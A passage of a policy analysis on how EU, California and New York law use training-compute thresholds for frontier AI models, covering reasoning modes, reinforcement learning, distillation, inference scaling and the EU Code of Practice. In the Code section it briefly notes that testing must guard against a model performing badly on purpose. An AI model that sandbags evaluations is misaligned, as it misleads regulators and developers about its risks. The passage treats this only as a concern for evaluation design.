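The last row resembles GPT-5.6 Sol's result in OpenAI's own ARC-AGI-3 harness. A system can therefore become more capable while its training compute stays the same and its inference compute falls.

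### Four changes to a model under each law

The table shows how the three laws apply to changes that the original developer makes to its own model. New York's entries match California's because New York's amended law uses the same definition.

| Change | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Higher reasoning effort | Same model, same training compute | Neither a new nor a modified model |
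| New "pro" mode on the same weights | Same model, same training compute | Probably neither, though "version" is open to interpretation |
| Further reinforcement learning | Same model, more training compute | More training compute. A modified model if the change is substantial |
| Smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs | Unclear. Probably a new model if it has its own large pretraining run | Probably a new model, covered only if its own total is above 10^26 |

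It is unclear whether the pro mode can count as a "substantially modified version" of the model when its weights are exactly the same. The ordinary meaning of "modified" suggests it can't, and both state laws describe modifications as something that takes training compute. But a developer could adopt a broader reading in its framework, which would be sensible if the mode made the model much better at hacking. If the developer also trained the model to work in the new mode, that training counts as further reinforcement learning.

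Reinforcement learning can push a model over a threshold. A model pretrained with 9 × 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 if its developer spent another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Much of that computation is inference that generates the model's practice attempts. The EU's general rule appears to count this inference because it contributes to the model's abilities. The state laws are less explicit about what "computing for" reinforcement learning includes.

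EU rules are also unclear on whether training after release counts towards the compute threshold. In a recital to the AI Act, the count covers work done "prior to deployment". But in its guidelines, the Commission tells providers to monitor the total throughout the model's life, so it evidently expects later training to count.

If another company does the reinforcement learning, the one-third test may miss an important change. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the extra training needed for a model to benefit from more inference can take very little computing power and still improve its performance significantly. The Commission could still treat the company as a provider, because the one-third figure is only an indication of a significant change. California's law covers the company only if the company itself has used enough computing power to meet the threshold.

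Distillation is the hardest case, and the guidelines mention it as one reason it is difficult to say where one model ends and another begins. If the smaller model starts from the larger model's weights, the provider has to include the compute used to train those weights. If it starts from scratch, the provider counts the compute used to train the smaller model and to generate any private synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the larger model.

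Suppose a company trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, all written by a model with 100 billion active parameters. Training the small model takes 6 × 2 × 10^10 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Writing the text takes another 2 × 10^24, for a total of 3.2 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. If the larger model wrote ten times as much text and the company kept the best tenth, the total would be about 2.1 × 10^25, which is above it. Publishing all the text would bring the total back down to 1.2 × 10^24, because the guidelines exclude compute used to produce public data, even though the small model's abilities could be the same.

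### The argument that inference scaling breaks the thresholds

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that a model trained with less compute than a threshold could perform like one above it if users gave it enough inference. His rule of thumb measures both kinds of compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × extra orders of magnitude of inference

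Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference. The formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, close to the level of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. By the same formula, the model would need only about 27 times the usual inference to match one trained with 10^25 FLOP. If a normal answer took 10,000 tokens, that would be 270,000 tokens, which is a small budget for an agent.

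The factor of 0.7 is rough. According to Ord, earlier research suggests that ten times more inference is often worth between half and one order of magnitude of pretraining. Across that range, the model in his example could end up anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28. The benefit also depends on the task, and Ord expects it to be largest where answers can be checked or where people would need a long time to think. McFadyen and colleagues also found in their budget tests that the gains varied widely between benchmarks.

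Ord also acknowledges that many techniques reach a plateau that no amount of inference can overcome, though he expected developers to keep raising that plateau. Running a weak model 100,000 times longer may gain a person very little. But someone planning a cyberattack can spend their whole budget on the few tasks that matter, whereas a developer that scales up pretraining pays more for everything the model does.

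Ord wrote in early 2025, after reports that larger pretraining runs were giving disappointing results. His argument doesn't depend on training compute having stopped growing, and Bertuzzi's forecast of tens of models above 10^25 suggests that it is still growing.

Later research has mostly reached a similar position. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Hooker, who considers compute thresholds shortsighted because they leave out inference and depend on a stable relationship between training and capability. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to get around the thresholds, including using more inference than would normally be optimal. The paper concludes from this literature that training thresholds are still useful for initial screening but can't be the whole system of regulation.

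### The defence that a threshold is only a first filter

That conclusion is close to what some supporters of thresholds had argued from the start. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Ord cites, argued in 2024 that training compute should identify which models need closer scrutiny, while other evidence should determine what their developers have to do. Compute suits this purpose because a company can estimate it cheaply before training, when there is no model to test. A threshold also spares the great majority of developers this scrutiny, since their models are unlikely to be dangerous.

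A first filter can include some harmless models, since later checks can release them, but missing a dangerous one is more serious. Inference scaling makes missing one more likely, though perhaps less so than Ord's formula suggests. Large inference budgets have tended to help newer models more than older ones, at least on FrontierMath. If the models that benefit most from inference also tend to be those trained with the most compute, the thresholds will already cover many of them. The main reason for doubt is that distilled models can be strong despite using little training compute.

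The defence works better for the EU than for California and New York. A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations can still fall under the EU's rules if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. In the two states, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the definition whatever it can do, so the threshold is the only filter. Missing a model matters less there, because the state laws mostly require transparency.

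The EU's second check also depends on how the model was configured for testing. A provider above the threshold can argue, based partly on benchmark results, that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The guidelines strongly advise providers to describe expected tool use and context length, among other details, but don't list reasoning effort, token budgets or the number of attempts. A provider could therefore submit a low-effort score that makes its model look well behind. The Commission should ask for results at maximum effort and in a good harness before it accepts the argument.

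### Capability tests, developer thresholds and inference counts

The most direct alternative is to regulate models by what they can do in tests. This would cover a distilled model with dangerous abilities and exempt a large but harmless one. It would also make the law depend on the testing configuration. A rule for any model that scores over 60% on a hacking test would mean little unless it specified the harness, the budget and the number of attempts, and any configuration it specified would soon be out of date. Tests also can't give a regulator advance notice of a training run, and testing every small model would be expensive, so tests work best as a second stage.

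Another option is to regulate developers by size, as California and New York already do in part. New York's amendment replaced a compute-based test for large developers with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The federal FRONTIER Act would sort developers into several tiers. The "very large" tier would cover developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in certain expenditures, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

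A test based on a developer's revenue doesn't depend on effort levels or on where one model ends and another begins. If a law covered everything a large developer released, a new pro mode or a distilled model would need no separate classification. None of these laws goes that far, because each applies only to developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold. Under a revenue test, a small company, or one that gives its model away, could also release something dangerous and stay exempt. A revenue test therefore works better alongside a test of the model than in place of one.

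If inference compute were added to the total, it would be hard to say which inference to count. If the law counted all use, a popular model would pass the threshold through popularity alone. At a trillion tokens a day, the model with 100 billion active parameters would use 10^25 FLOP in 50 days, even if nobody asked it anything difficult. Counting the inference used on one task would be more relevant to capability, but the developer can't know in advance how much a user will use, and it can't observe the use of open weights at all. As Ord puts it, the current approach regulates dangerous objects, while a count of inference would also depend on how people use them.

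Ord suggests a compromise in which the rules cover all models above 10^26 FLOP, plus models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if they have been trained to benefit from high inference compute. He concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Because most leading models now have such training, it would also do little more than lower the threshold.

Inference compute is more practical as a reason to retest, because a company knows when it starts selling a mode that uses much more compute.

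### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, takes roughly this approach. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing doesn't give them a legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonised standards can do that, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

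The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation when they test models with systemic risk. They must reduce the danger of underestimating a model, including when it performs badly on purpose. The methods the Code mentions include fine-tuning the model, rewriting prompts, and adjusting inference compute, harnesses and tools.

The Code also sets two minimum standards. Tests must match the elicitation that relevant misusers could manage, and they must match how people are likely to use the model, with equivalent harnesses and tools. A company that tests a model only in its default chat settings would fail the first standard if misusers could run the model in a better harness. It would fail the second if it also planned to sell the model as a programming agent.

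For each model, signatories prepare a report for the EU's AI Office describing the model's architecture, abilities and development. The report also covers the versions that are or will be available, including how their safeguards and risks differ. This partly makes up for the broad legal meaning of "model". Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may count as one model under EU law, but a report on them would have to explain how the two versions differ.

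Signatories also have to update the report when a change seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools and an increase in inference compute. A new pro mode could therefore require an update even though it adds no training compute and doesn't create a new model.

The Code doesn't set a token budget, an effort level or a number of attempts. Such numbers would soon be out of date, but without them the company has to judge what a capable misuser could manage, and the AI Office has to check that judgment. Outsiders may not be able to check it, because the full report goes to the AI Office and companies only have to publish a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.
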